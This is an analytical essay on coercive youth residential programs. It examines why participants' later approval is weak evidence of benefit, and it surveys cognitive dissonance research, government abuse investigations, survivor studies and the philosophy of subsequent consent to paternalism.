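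Participants' approval could match their outcomes perfectly and still not show whether a program helped them. Suppose that every man in the Cambridge-Somerville treatment group who did well had approved of the program and every man who did badly had disapproved. The program would have had a 58 percent approval rate, even though 68 percent of the controls did well without it.

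## How a program can shape what participants say and believe

The men in the Cambridge-Somerville study had little to gain by praising their counselors thirty years later. In a coercive youth program, staff decide when teenagers can call home and when they can leave, which gives the teenagers a strong reason to praise the program. Some say it is helping them when they don't believe it is. Others come to believe it, and the program may have produced that belief whether or not it helped them. Teenagers who were only pretending can stop once they get home, while those who came to believe it can go on believing it for the rest of their lives.

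### How the rules reward agreement

In the child welfare magazine *Children's Voice*, Chatfield lists seven features of programs that he calls "totalistic":

- students policing one another
- limits on communication
- authority concentrated in the staff
- status levels
- confession and confrontation in group therapy
- strict rules and punishments
- a philosophy of total personal transformation

He uses "totalistic" as a neutral term and does not regard such programs as inherently harmful. Of the 223 people who filled out his questionnaire, 212 (95 percent) rated their program as highly totalistic. They had heard about the study from authors and treatment professionals, so that percentage doesn't describe programs in general.

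Suppose a 15-year-old girl arrives convinced that she doesn't belong in the program. She starts on the lowest level, with few privileges, and has to show progress to move up. If staff judged only her behavior, she could do that by going to class and not hitting anyone. But if the program aims to transform her as a person, staff also judge her attitude, and they won't consider her to have progressed if she follows every rule but still says she doesn't need treatment.

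A participant may want to complain to her parents, but if staff read her letters and listen to her calls, she can lose her next call for doing so. Her parents may not believe her anyway, because the program has warned them that teenagers complain in order to come home. The warning is persuasive because some teenagers do. After a few weeks, her letters become cheerful, and her parents think she is recovering.

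In group sessions, other students challenge a newcomer's account of herself. Students on higher levels have to show progress too, and confronting her is one way to do it. If she says that she only smoked marijuana on weekends, they can call that denial. Confessing ends the confrontation, so a newcomer with little to confess has a reason to exaggerate.

She also doesn't know when she will go home. A jail sentence usually has an end date, but a program can keep a student until staff consider her ready or her parents stop paying. Agreeing that she needed the program is one of the few things she can do to leave sooner.

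Not every program combines all of this, and a good therapist would want to hear her disagree. But when participants have to express agreement before they are released, staff can't easily tell which of them are sincere.

Critics have long compared such methods to brainwashing. *Individual Rights and the Federal Role in Behavior Modification*, a 1974 report by the staff of a U.S. Senate subcommittee on constitutional rights, discussed The Seed, the Florida drug program modeled on Synanon. It likened the program's methods to those North Korea had used on prisoners in the early 1950s. That comparison suggests less lasting change than the word "brainwashing" does. Many American prisoners in Korea cooperated with their captors in some way, but only 21 of several thousand refused to go home when the war ended.

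### What praise is worth inside a program

Suppose a program has 200 students and half of them privately think it is helping. Of the 100 who think so, 99 tell the staff. Of the 100 who don't, 90 say the same thing because they want to go home. The staff then hear praise from 189 students, of whom 99 mean it. Hearing a student praise the program therefore raises the chance that the student thinks it is helping only from 50 to 52 percent.

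If an outsider asked in confidence, perhaps only 20 of the 100 doubters would still praise the program. Then 99 of the 119 positive answers, or 83 percent, would be sincere. The students' opinions would be the same, but their answers would be much better evidence because less would depend on what they said.

Complaints to staff would be more informative than praise in this example, since 10 of the 11 students who complain mean it. That figure would fall if many students who thought the program was helping complained anyway, in the hope of going home.

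Release from a program removes the strongest pressure to praise it, but not all of it. A 19-year-old whose parents are paying for college may not want to tell them that they wasted $100,000, and a graduate who works for the program may risk their job by criticizing it. An independent adult who still praises a program ten years later probably means it. But people can sincerely believe a program helped them for reasons that have little to do with whether it worked.

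### Valuing what was hard to get through

One possible cause of later approval is *effort justification*, which means valuing something more because one suffered to get it. The idea comes from cognitive dissonance theory, according to which people feel uncomfortable when their thoughts conflict and try to reduce the discomfort. The thought "I went through something awful" conflicts with "it was for nothing". Participants can't undo the experience, but they can persuade themselves that they got something valuable from it.

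In the classic test, *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Aronson and Mills recruited 63 college women for discussions about the psychology of sex and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group had to pass a severe "embarrassment test" by reading 12 obscene words and two vivid descriptions of sex aloud to the experimenter. Another read five milder words, such as "petting", and the third took no test.

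Each woman then listened over headphones to what she thought was a live discussion. It was a recording, which the researchers had made as dull as they could. Three students talked haltingly about the sexual behavior of lower animals. The women rated the discussion and the speakers on 17 scales, each from 0 to 15.

| Admission test | Women | Average total (maximum 255) | Average per scale |
|---|---|---|---|
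| None | 21 | 166.7 | 9.8 |
| Mild | 21 | 171.1 | 10.1 |
| Severe | 21 | 195.3 | 11.5 |

The difference between the severe and mild groups corresponds to an effect size of about 0.7. The women were randomly assigned to the tests, so the difference can't be due to keener women putting up with the harsher one. The mild test made no appreciable difference, which fits the theory because women who read five tame words had little to justify.

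Even the women who took no test rated this discussion well above the middle of the scale. Aronson and Mills thought that some of them may have been reluctant to criticize fellow students. Here too, it is therefore hard to tell whether the women believed what they said, especially because they gave some of their ratings aloud to the man who had just tested them.

A follow-up, *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966), used electric shocks instead of sexual material to try to rule out other explanations, such as the possibility that the material had simply made the women more interested. Strong shocks raised the ratings only when the women took them as an admission test. Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, repeated the original experiment with 70 people and found that the effect of a severe initiation depended on whether participants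 also received a reward for completing it.

These experiments support the idea that hardship can raise people's opinion of a group. But they involved only a few minutes of discomfort, and the participants could refuse. One woman in the 1959 study did refuse, and the researchers left her out.

### Effort as a treatment

In *Cognitive dissonance and psychotherapy* (1985), Danny Axsom and Joel Cooper tested whether effort could produce a real benefit. One group of overweight people received a bogus therapy of mental tasks that took a lot of effort but were unrelated to weight loss. A second group received a version that took little effort, and a third got no treatment.

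After three weeks, the high-effort group had lost slightly more weight than the others. After six months the difference had grown and was highly significant, and a reliable difference remained a year after the first sessions. If the result is right, a person could go through a strenuous but otherwise useless treatment, truly improve and credit the treatment. The program would have contributed to the improvement, but any other strenuous task might have worked as well.

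Axsom and Cooper thought that the effect required both effort and a conscious decision to make it. Programs could cite this result to argue that a month of hard hiking might help a teenager partly because it is hard, but the argument would not apply to a teenager whom two men took from her bed at night, because she did not decide to make the effort.

Evidence on whether choice matters in therapy is mixed. Cooper's earlier experiments, in *Reducing fears and increasing assertiveness*, gave some people who were afraid of snakes a version of a real therapy and had others just do physical exercises. Both kinds of effort helped people who had freely chosen them. But in *The effect of dissonance reduction in psychotherapy*, a study of 36 people with the same fear, everyone improved about equally regardless of how much choice they had.

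### The failed replication

A much larger experiment has since cast doubt on the role of choice in a related dissonance effect. Psychologists had long reported that people who argue for a view they oppose come to like it better, provided they feel free to refuse. People who are required to argue for it can blame the experimenter, so in theory they have less need to change their minds.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people become more supportive of a position after writing arguments for it. The study recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Experimenters asked most of them to write arguments for an unpopular university policy, usually higher tuition, reminding some that they could refuse and simply telling others to begin. A third group suggested topics for future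 university committees. All the students then rated their support for the unpopular policy from 1 to 9, with 9 the highest.

| Task | How free students felt to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Argue for the policy, with a reminder that they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 |
| Argue for the policy, on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 |
| Suggest other topics | 6.91 | 2.14 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no effect on their opinions. Arguing for the policy changed their opinions by about half a point on the scale (an effect size of 0.26), whether or not they felt free.

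This result weakens some claims about coercive programs more than others. The study did not test effort justification, because nobody suffered to obtain anything. In *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), ten of the researchers accept that they tested only one procedure and did not disprove dissonance theory. But the older research on that procedure looks fragile. The experiment they chose to repeat had ten students in each group, and its reported effect size was very large, at 2.40. Of the roughly one hundred earlier studies they listed, the largest had 308 participants, and none had registered its analysis plan in advance.

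The 1959 initiation experiment and the weight-loss study both come from dissonance research, and the 1959 experiment had only 21 women per group. It is reasonable to think that hardship sometimes makes people value a program more, but there is no good basis for estimating how often this happens in wilderness therapy, or for dismissing a graduate's gratitude as dissonance.

The replication also weakens the argument that forced participants are immune to attitude change because they had no choice. Students who followed instructions changed their views as much as those who felt free to refuse. They may have persuaded themselves by thinking up reasons, which requires no discomfort. Among students who argued for the policy after being told they could refuse, those who felt more uncomfortable ended up less favorable to it. If discomfort drove the change, they should have ended up more favorable.

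A program does something similar when it has a girl write to her parents about why she needed treatment, or explain it to a newcomer. She might begin by saying what staff want to hear and end up partly believing it. But the effect in the experiment was small. Students who had argued for the policy still strongly opposed it, with average support below 3 out of 9. They wrote for no more than five minutes, and nobody knows whether months of repetition would strengthen or weaken the effect.

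Critics of the replication objected that the students who got instructions still felt moderately free, so the experiment may not have tested low choice. Sleegers and colleagues replied that low-choice groups in nine earlier studies had reported feeling even freer, and researchers had still claimed those studies supported the theory. That reply is fair in a dispute about laboratory methods, but it doesn't help much in applying the results to a locked boarding school, because none of the students had as little choice as a teenager there.

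### Remembering a worse past

People can also overrate a program because they misremember what they were like before it. They judge whether they have improved by comparing themselves now with how they remember being, and that memory can become more negative over time.

Michael Conway and Michael Ross tested this in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984). Students rated their own study skills and then either took a study-skills course or stayed on a waiting list. The course did not help, but students who completed it remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, according to a short summary in MindGlitch's *Change Bias*. Students on the waiting list did not show this bias.

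Suppose a student rated her skills 5 out of 10 before the course and would still rate them 5 afterward. If she remembers the first rating as 3, she will report an improvement of 2 points. She isn't lying, and her view of her present skills is accurate. A researcher could catch the error only by looking up the first rating.

A former participant who says "I would be dead or in jail" relies on a memory of how bad things were, and few people have a written record to check it against. Programs that reward confession might distort that memory. A boy who exaggerated his drug use to satisfy his group, and repeated the story for a year, may come to remember the exaggerated version. This effect is plausible but untested. Some teenagers were in as much danger as they remember.

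Errors in memory don't always make a program look better. *Quality Assessment and Modulating Factors on Self-Regulatory Behavior in Peer-Assisted Medical Learning* covers 335 participants in practical courses, who rated themselves on 35 skills before the course and later rated their earlier level again. The two ratings differed significantly for 23 skills, and for 22 of those the later rating was higher. Perhaps participants had underestimated themselves until they saw what the skill involved. They also reported improvement on all 35 skills, so they didn't need to invent a worse past to feel that the course had been worthwhile.

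Some of the change in how people see their past selves happens without any program. People generally see themselves as improving over time compared with their peers, and *Autobiographical Memory and Conceptions of Self* suggests that this sense of improvement is sometimes an illusion that flatters the current self. In the studies it describes, people praised or criticized the same former self depending on how distant it felt. A 30-year-old may therefore judge their 15-year-old self harshly even if they weren't in a program at that age.

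### When the later opinion is the better one

People may also change their minds because their judgment has improved. Many 15-year-olds underestimate the risks of heroin or of getting into a car with a drunk friend. By 25, they may have watched a friend die, or had a child and understood how frightened their own parents were. Justin Levine, who resisted treatment at Telos and later returned to work there, may have learned something about himself that he couldn't see as a teenager.

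Because a program can influence what participants think of it, a grateful adult might have felt much the same if the program hadn't helped, so the gratitude is weaker evidence that it did. The adult's opinion could still be correct. Schools and good therapists also change what people believe, often by giving them better reasons, and a program could demand agreement, make a teenager suffer and still have helped.

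The same caution applies when former participants turn against a program. Some former clients of Straight worked there as counselors before becoming its critics. They might have learned as adults that what they had taken for therapy was not normal treatment, and they might no longer have had a job or friendships that depended on approving of the program. Other former participants might also have influenced them, since a survivor group can welcome some stories more warmly than others. But this pressure is not comparable to a program's, because a survivor group can't keep anyone from going home.

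Participants can come to value a program more while trusting it less to keep them out of trouble, as happened at the Texas school district's boot camp.

In interviews for his thesis, Chatfield asked separately about life in the program, its immediate effects and its long-term impact. Interviewees described personal growth, practical benefits and negative changes, and both improved and impaired social skills. But they were 19 to 53 years old when interviewed, so even what they said they had thought at the time was a memory, which may have changed along with their opinion of the program.

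### Opinions recorded over time

In a better study, researchers would interview the same teenagers repeatedly, starting at admission. They would first record the teenagers' problems and what they thought of being sent away, so that nobody had to rely on memory later. During the stay, an independent interviewer would ask for their opinion in confidence, and the researchers would compare the answers with what they told staff. The interviews would continue for about ten years and include people who left early and a comparison group of similar teenagers who stayed home.

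The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation for approval | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Saying what staff reward | More approval to staff than in confidence, and a drop after release |
| Effort justification | More approval after harsher stays, even in confidence and with equal outcomes |
| Revised memory | Participants remember their earlier problems as worse than the admission records show, by more than the comparison group does |
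| Growing up | Approval rises slowly in the years after release, and the comparison group also comes to see its parents' decisions more kindly |
| Real help | Participants do better than the comparison group |

More than one explanation can be true of the same person. The effect of harshness is also hard to isolate, because programs may be harsher with teenagers who resist more. If a program relaxed its rules on a fixed date, researchers could avoid this problem by comparing teenagers who arrived shortly before the change with those who arrived shortly after.

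The long study of a Midwestern residential program showed that following people for this long is difficult but possible. Wilderness programs and boarding schools already send families questionnaires at admission and discharge, so they could easily add a confidential question about whether the teenager wants to be there.

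## What abuse investigations and survivor accounts establish

Investigators have established from autopsies, police files and programs' own paperwork that some teenagers died because staff ignored their symptoms or held them face down, and that some programs misled parents. Surveys can't include teenagers who died in a program, and people who were abused in one may not want to answer. Neither the investigators' records nor the studies in which former participants describe harm can show how often these things happen.

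### How investigators find out what happened

The most detailed public investigations of private programs come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. *Residential Treatment Programs* (Kutz and O'Connell, 2007) examined ten deaths of teenagers between 1990 and 2004. The investigators chose only closed court cases, read police, autopsy and state inspection reports, and interviewed staff, lawyers, police and parents where they could. *Residential Programs* (Kutz, 2008) added eight closed cases, four of death and four of abuse, and reported what investigators heard when they posed as parents and telephoned programs.

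In one abuse case, records supplement a former participant's memory. A New York boy entered a New Jersey program in 1994, when he was 14, and staff kept him there for four years, past his 18th birthday. He told GAO that on his first visit two patients questioned him for about six hours, until he confessed to drug use that he says never happened. His account is the only evidence given for that questioning. But staff had little reason to exaggerate their use of restraint, and the records show more than 250 restraints. The staff's own incident reports show that they restrained him on 26 separate days after he turned 18, at least twice for more than 12 hours.

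Records usually establish what happened more clearly than who was to blame. In 2005, a staff member at a Texas treatment center held a 12-year-old, 87-pound boy face down until he stopped moving. The boy died of suffocation. The state's child protection agency alleged physical abuse, the death certificate listed the death as an accident, a grand jury declined to bring charges, and the boy's siblings won a civil settlement. Nobody disputed that the restraint took place. After the staff member demonstrated it for the police, they found that it broke the program's rules. The program had already reprimanded him for injuring a youth in 2002.

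Investigators can sometimes roughly estimate how common a practice is at a single facility. After a 16-year-old died during a restraint in Pennsylvania in 2006, the state's disability rights organization interviewed 45 residents, and 29 of them said staff had restrained them. Residents interviewed on site are a better sample than people who answer a call in a survivor group, though fear of staff could still affect what they say.

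There is no national figure for abuse in private youth programs. In 2007, some states did not license private programs, and states reported abuse to the federal database voluntarily. Thirty-three states reported that 1,619 staff members were involved in incidents of abuse in 2005, but that total includes both public and private programs. Kutz and O'Connell also found thousands of allegations made since 1990. They did not verify these allegations and warned readers not to treat them as proof.

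### Ten deaths and a common mistake

Five of the ten teenagers in the 2007 investigation died of heat or dehydration. The others died of an untreated ulcer, an artery severed during a restraint, a fall, suicide, and complications of a probable spider bite. Eight had been in wilderness therapy programs, one of which was also a residential school. Kutz and O'Connell found significant evidence of bad management in most of the cases, including untrained staff, too little food, and hikes without radios or first aid kits.

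In many of the cases, staff thought a dying teenager was pretending. In 1990, a 15-year-old girl on a desert hike vomited water and stumbled for two days before she collapsed. In 2002, a staff member hid behind a tree for ten minutes to see whether an unconscious boy was "faking it". At a Missouri boot camp, the medical officer said a boy who could hardly move was faking, and staff hung a 20-pound sandbag around his neck because he was too weak to exercise. In one of the 2008 cases, a program nurse told a boy with chest pains that his trouble breathing was "in your head".

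Staff who expect teenagers to complain in order to get home may miss a medical emergency, and this suspicion was sometimes wrong in cases where teenagers died. The deaths don't show how often teenagers exaggerate, but programs can call a doctor without knowing that.

The files also show that four of the ten deaths happened at programs linked by a few people, which parents could hardly have learned by talking to other families. The owner of one Utah program was charged with negligent homicide after a 16-year-old girl died in June 1990. He was acquitted, but the state put him on its registry of child abusers, and he went on to open programs elsewhere. One of his former administrators had founded the program where the 15-year-old died a month earlier, and later joined a third program where another girl died. Two more of his former employees started the program where a boy died of the untreated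 ulcer in 1994.

The girl who died in June 1990 collapsed on the third day. Her mother had asked about safety and said staff "boasted of a 13-year flawless safety record".

### What undercover callers heard

For the 2008 investigation, GAO staff invented troubled teenagers and called ten programs and four referral services, which claim to help parents choose a program. Callers to one referral service described three children with very different problems, and each time the agent recommended the same Missouri boot camp. The service's agents did not mention that its owner was married to the owner of the camp.

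A representative of a Texas wilderness program said that the trade group NATSAP "absolutely" inspected it, but NATSAP did not inspect its members. Another agent said that with whole-grain food, exercise and rest, bipolar disorder and depression "just go away after awhile". A third advised a father to tell his wife that the place was a college preparatory school, because she would refuse if she knew what kind of teenagers went there.

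A survey of satisfied parents would have uncovered these statements less reliably, since parents who believed them had no reason to complain. But GAO did not choose the 14 businesses at random, and Kutz wrote that the results could not be applied to the whole industry. GAO also did not try to measure whether programs helped anyone.

### The Senate investigation of four companies

In June 2024 the Senate Finance Committee published *Warehouses of Neglect*, a report on its two-year investigation of Universal Health Services, Acadia Healthcare, Devereux Advanced Behavioral Health and Vivant Behavioral Healthcare. These four providers run residential treatment facilities for children with acute behavioral health needs, often paid for by Medicaid or child welfare agencies. Some of these children lead very different lives from teenagers whose parents pay for a boarding school, though the two groups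 sometimes end up in the same buildings.

The Senate Finance Committee found physical, sexual and verbal abuse, improper restraint and seclusion, unsafe buildings, and a lack of the treatment that public money was paying for, according to its report *Wyden Investigation Exposes Systemic Taxpayer-Funded Child Abuse and Neglect*. It concluded that the risk of harm is "endemic to the operating model", because companies earn more by filling beds and keeping costs low. Its evidence included the companies' own documents. In a letter referring the findings to the Justice Department, for instance, the committee cited papers that Acadia prepared in 2019 as part of a plan to correct problems at one facility.

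Similar failures at facilities run by several large companies are hard to blame on a few bad employees, and the financial explanation is plausible. But calling them "endemic" is a claim about their causes. Testing it would require comparing abuse rates at facilities with different owners and payment systems, and nobody has the data to do that properly.

### What the 2024 act requires

The Stop Institutional Child Abuse Act, which became law on December 23, 2024, could produce some of that data. U.S. Congress gave the federal health department 45 days to seek a contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for a study of youth residential programs. The first report is due within three years of the law's enactment, by late December 2027, with further reports every two years for a decade. They must cover:

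- how common and how severe abuse, neglect and deaths are
- who funds and regulates the programs, and what accreditation bodies require
- data on restraint, seclusion and length of stay
- whether young people can live safely at home and stay in school at least 12 months after discharge

The law covers wilderness programs, boot camps, therapeutic boarding schools, treatment centers and group homes, but not state-licensed hospitals or licensed foster homes. It does not directly regulate the programs it covers, which may help explain why IECA, an association of educational consultants who earn a living from placements, urged the president to sign it.

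Accounts of the study's progress conflict. Straight Arrow News' *Paris Hilton's Stop Institutional Child Abuse Act was supposed to address behavioral programs*, published in 2026, describes it as underway. NATSAP says the health department cannot start it, and its statement is more specific because it names the agency responsible, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration. If the work is still stalled, the first report will probably miss its deadline.

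Another bill, released by the Senate Finance Committee, would go further, with annual state inspections of treatment facilities and a GAO study of how they market themselves.

### Findings from 2026

Recent investigations cover very different institutions, and their numbers can't be added together.

Fox Run is one of Ohio's largest residential treatment centers for young people. In *How Fox Run Treatment Center Traumatized Troubled Children*, Hailer and Mahajan (2026) reviewed five years of police visits for The Marshall Project, a criminal justice news organization. Officers came about 87 times, or once every 21 days on average, including 52 visits for assaults and 17 for sexual assaults. A police visit doesn't confirm a crime, and a facility that calls the police promptly will have more visits than one that hides incidents. Still, the visits provide evidence of frequent serious trouble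 without relying on former residents' memories. The article also draws on accounts from residents and former staff, and describes how Paitin Pahoundis fled barefoot through the snow one night in January 2022 and had to turn back.

Twenty-four former students who had attended New Lifehouse Academy in Oklahoma over the past decade spoke to The Frontier. They described forced exercise, restricted food and outdoor labor as punishments. Some said staff had pushed or punched them, and others said staff had sat on them until their legs went numb or they struggled to breathe. Three reported sexual advances by staff. A former student who attended from 2014 to 2016 made similar claims about restraint and exercise in a federal lawsuit in August 2026. Medical records confirm that Mary Baerg needed stitches on the night she ran away, but they do not show what had happened at the school before that.

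The operator, Adult & Teen Challenge of Oklahoma, would not discuss the lawsuit but said that staff are trained to report abuse and that it passes all allegations to the police and the state, as the law requires. Several former students, however, said that the school had ignored their complaints or that nobody had believed them. The school has no license to provide mental health treatment and operates largely outside state oversight, so fewer official records exist that could show who is right.

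In May 2026, Utah officials temporarily barred Provo Canyon School from accepting new clients because, they said, staff had not sought immediate medical care for a seriously injured student (Schoenbaum, 2026, *Paris Hilton returns to Utah 'troubled teen' facility to support others*). The boy's mother alleged in a lawsuit that another resident had slammed the 13-year-old's head on the ground, fracturing his jaw and injuring his brain. The school said privacy law prevented it from commenting on individual cases. The state's action is evidence about the current management, but Paris Hilton's account is not, because the school has changed owners since her stay in the 1990s.

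The largest count covers juvenile detention and correctional facilities, which hold young people whom police or courts have sent there. Few of their critics or defenders would call these facilities therapy. *Havens of Harm* (Mendel, Rovner and Lewis, 2026) found clear evidence or credible allegations of abuse between 2015 and 2026 in 247 of them, in 41 states and the District of Columbia. The count shows that abuse in youth detention is geographically widespread, but it combines evidence with allegations, counts facilities rather than victims, and does not cover private wilderness programs or boarding schools.

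### What former participants tell researchers

Researchers who question former participants can ask about things that police files don't record, such as humiliation, fear and friendship. For *Troubling the 'troubled teen' industry*, Golightley (2020) surveyed more than 100 former students of therapeutic boarding schools online. About 90 percent rated their experience as negative or very negative.

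Golightley, who also attended such a school, posted the questionnaire on Facebook, Twitter, LinkedIn and Reddit and asked both NATSAP and the critical group ASTART to share it. Most respondents found the link through reposts in Facebook groups, so the results can't be used to estimate the share of all students who had a bad experience. A school's survey of its own graduates can't be used that way either.

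Golightley then interviewed 16 people, selecting them partly to get a mix of positive and negative experiences and partly to include people from marginalized groups. The article describes three of them in detail, all of whom had negative experiences. Their parents had sent them away in the 2000s without their full knowledge or consent. Years later they still had anxiety, nightmares about the schools and difficulty trusting people. One, whom Golightley calls Lukas, remembered staff making him sleep on a mattress in the hallway as a punishment.

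Another, Christina, tried to write to her parents about the conditions, but staff told them she was manipulating them. GAO's death files contain the same suspicion, recorded by people who had never met her. That makes her account more credible on this point, though it doesn't confirm what happened at her school. Christina also said that students had to "fake it till you make it" to get out, and Jasmine, the third, described "good behaviour, despite inward dissent", so staff could easily have taken either of them for a success.

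Even these accounts include some positive experiences. All three stayed in touch with friends from school, and Christina called hers "my bestest friends". Her school did not allow students to exchange addresses, so she and her friends hid theirs in made-up book chapter titles. Someone can value the friendships and still think the school did harm. Some of the former students interviewed for The Conversation also said they had benefited.

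In *Quality of experience in residential care programmes* (2020), Chatfield and colleagues asked 214 adults about 75 treatment settings, mostly residential, that parents had paid for. They measured how good the experience had been and how far the program had the "totalistic" features that Chatfield lists, such as strict limits on communication. People who described more totalistic programs reported worse experiences.

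This fits what critics say about these methods, but both scores come from the same person's memory. People's current feelings about a program may bias how they remember its rules, so that those who hate it remember stricter rules than those who love it. Written rules from the time would give a better measure of the program. The survey also averaged fewer than three respondents per setting, which is too few to rate individual programs.

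The study found no significant link between the quality of the experience and forcible transport, length of stay or decade of entry. The transport result counts against some critics' view that transport is the main source of harm, and the decade result counts against some programs' claim that the abuses belong to the past. Neither is strong evidence, because a sample of 214 volunteers could miss a moderate difference.

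Former participants also sent written statements to the Senate committee for its 2024 hearing. Oates (2024), for example, described violent restraint and isolation at Provo Canyon School, and dangerously low staffing at a psychiatric hospital where she later worked. Several statements share the same opening and almost the same list of proposed reforms, so the writers evidently used a template. The details of their experiences differ from person to person, so the shared wording is no sign that the experiences were invented. But identically worded requests for a reform should not be counted as independent judgments that it would work.

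Kayetta Hammond, a former resident and intern at a Teen Challenge girls' academy in Kansas City, wrote that the program had brainwashed girls into thinking it was the best thing that had ever happened to them. Those girls might say that Hammond had misunderstood their faith. An outsider could check some of the conditions Hammond describes, such as limits on food and the use of shackles, but couldn't settle the disagreement by counting the people on each side.

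### What the industry replies

The most serious reply is that some young people need residential care. The National Association for Behavioral Healthcare (2024), which represents treatment providers, objected on the day the Senate report came out that the report left out the often life-saving work of licensed facilities. It pointed out that since 2010 the number of residential programs for young people had fallen by about 61 percent and the number of beds by 66 percent, while diagnoses of anxiety and depression had risen by more than a quarter between 2016 and 2020.

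Buttons (2025), in *The Radical Movement to Divest from Youth Residential Treatment*, argues that activists have unfairly equated residential treatment with abuse, and that the treatment declined because of their opposition rather than a lack of demand or poor results. Closures do harm if a suicidal teenager can no longer find a place. But existing facilities can be unsafe even when beds are short, and a rise in diagnoses doesn't show that residential care is the right treatment for most of those diagnosed. The Senate committee also wanted more money for care near home, which would address the same need.

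Programs also point to licenses and accreditation. Second Nature, the Utah wilderness program, says on its website that it has "an exemplary safety record" and undergoes state reviews and extensive audits, according to Straight Arrow News. A former participant has alleged that staff there carried out strip searches. Some of the programs in GAO's death cases were licensed and broke the terms of their licenses, and Provo Canyon School was licensed until Utah revoked its license. Licensing is still better than no oversight, and inspectors can close a program. The Senate committee urged accrediting bodies to monitor facilities more closely after finding violations, which suggests that it did not consider accreditation sufficient protection.

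Safety statistics are potentially the best of these replies, because they could show how rare serious harm is. The program that told a mother in 1990 that it had 13 flawless years may have been telling the truth, but one program's clean record is weak evidence about rare events. If the true risk of death were 3 in 1,000, a program would still have about a 5 percent chance of taking 1,000 teenagers without a death, so such a record can't comfortably rule out a risk that high.

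Pooling data from many programs would give a more precise figure, provided that someone independent collected the data. Staff who think a teenager is faking an illness won't record an illness. An injury rate would also exclude a student who left physically unharmed after weeks in isolation.

Some schools deny the accusations altogether. After more than a dozen former students of the Hyde School in Maine alleged forced labor and denial of basic necessities, the chair of its board wrote that their lawsuit "grossly mischaracterizes" the school. The case is still in court. Without evidence to test the claims, the number of plaintiffs and the firmness of the denial are not enough to settle them.

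### Why grateful alumni don't rebut documented abuse

Justin Levine says he never saw abuse at Telos, but people at the same program can have very different experiences. If staff at a school had seriously injured ten of the 500 students who had attended, the other 490 could truthfully say that staff had never seriously injured them. A parent who called 20 former students chosen at random would have about a two-in-three chance of reaching none of the ten. The chance would probably be higher if the school chose the 20.

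In Utah in 1994, a boy with an untreated ulcer died after being ill for about 20 days and losing 23 pounds during his month in a youth program. A court convicted one defendant of abuse or neglect, and five others pleaded guilty to charges that included negligent homicide. Yet the authorities found no abuse when they examined the 30 to 40 other young people enrolled at the time, so any of them could have written an honest letter thanking the program.

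Favorable testimony counts against some accusations. If a critic says that staff withheld food from every student every week, a student who lived in the same dormitory that year and remembers regular meals is a good witness for the school. Such testimony is much weaker against a claim that staff hurt one student behind a closed door.

### Why documented abuse doesn't give the average effect

GAO chose its cases because someone had died or suffered abuse, so the cases can't show what usually happens in a program. Longer lists have the same limitation. The advocacy group Unsilenced has listed 399 deaths of young people allegedly linked to treatment facilities, according to MindSite News (2024). To calculate a risk of death from that count, researchers would need to confirm the links and know how many young people entered the facilities over the same years. They would also need a comparison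 group, because some of these teenagers would have been at high risk of dying at home.

Even the number of young people in residential programs is uncertain. For 2022, the Manhattan Institute lists 33,728 in child welfare placements, 8,544 in mental health treatment centers and 27,587 in juvenile justice facilities. Some may appear in more than one count, and none of the three systems is designed to count teenagers whose parents placed them privately.

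Suppose 1,000 teenagers enter a program, staff badly abuse five of them, and treatment helps 100 others who would not have recovered at home. A study of average symptoms could correctly find a benefit. If the program instead helped nobody, the same study would find no benefit or slight harm. The police reports and medical files on the five would be the same in both cases.

Authorities can act on a single case without knowing a program's average outcomes. In May 2026, Utah stopped Provo Canyon School from taking new clients, citing the care of one injured student.

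## Whether later approval can justify coercion

Even a program that helped a teenager may have been wrong to use force. Some defenders appeal to subsequent consent, the idea that approval given afterward can make the use of force permissible. Philosophers and psychiatrists have developed more careful versions of this argument than those in program brochures.

### The best case for subsequent consent

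The argument that later approval justifies coercion belongs to the debate about paternalism. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) defines paternalism roughly as interfering with a person's liberty for that person's own good. Dworkin suggested that parents who restrict a child are making a "wager" that the child will eventually see that they were right. He meant this to limit parents to restrictions the child will come to welcome, rather than any that suit the parents.

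*Justifying Paternalism* (Carter, 1977) developed the idea into a general theory based on the person's actual consent, which may come after the act. In 1975 the psychiatrist Alan Stone had defended involuntary hospital treatment on similar grounds, arguing that patients who refuse treatment will later be grateful that doctors overruled them. His argument, known as the "thank you" theory, caught on quickly enough that Bloom, Shore and Treleaven surveyed judges about it in *Oregon's Civil Commitment Statute* (1979).

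*A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang, 2009) makes the fullest case that consent given after an act can justify it. Consent beforehand can make an act permissible, as it does with surgery. Chwang argues that it does so through an attitude of not minding, by which a person gives up the right to complain or demand compensation. Because people can also take that attitude after the act, Chwang concludes that later consent should sometimes count too.

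On this account, being glad about an act is different from consenting to it. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, not knowing that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into the bag. You can be glad this happened and still want the prankster to pay for the bag. Similarly, a former participant might be glad to have gone through a program and still think the transport company owes them an apology. In many testimonials, speakers express gladness without saying whether they have given up any complaint.

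Consent also covers only the person who gives it. Justin Levine can forgive his parents and his program for what they did to him, but he can't forgive them on behalf of another student at Telos or a teenager who arrives next year.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer made a more modest claim that avoids this difficulty. In his view, if a reasonable number of patients come to approve, that may show that doctors were right not to give the refusals too much weight, even though later approval doesn't cancel the earlier refusal. This claim depends on the share of all forced patients who later approve.

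### Why people accept more paternalism toward minors

John Stuart Mill, the best-known opponent of paternalism, applied his principle against it only to people "of ripe years". He argued partly that adults usually know their own interests better than anyone else, which is plainly untrue of a six-year-old. Dworkin finds a second argument in Mill, that choosing for oneself is valuable even when the choice is unwise. Mill thought this value also depended on mature faculties.

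Someone also has to make decisions for a child, and leaving the child alone is one of those decisions. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, points out that a child's values are still forming and that parents constantly shape them through schooling, food and piano lessons.

These reasons are strong for small children and weaken as children get older. A 17-year-old has fairly settled values and will soon be free to refuse treatment altogether. State laws set different age limits, such as 14 in California and 18 in Utah. Carter doubted that immaturity was a sufficient justification. It would justify overruling a child only when it caused the bad choice, not when the child lacked information.

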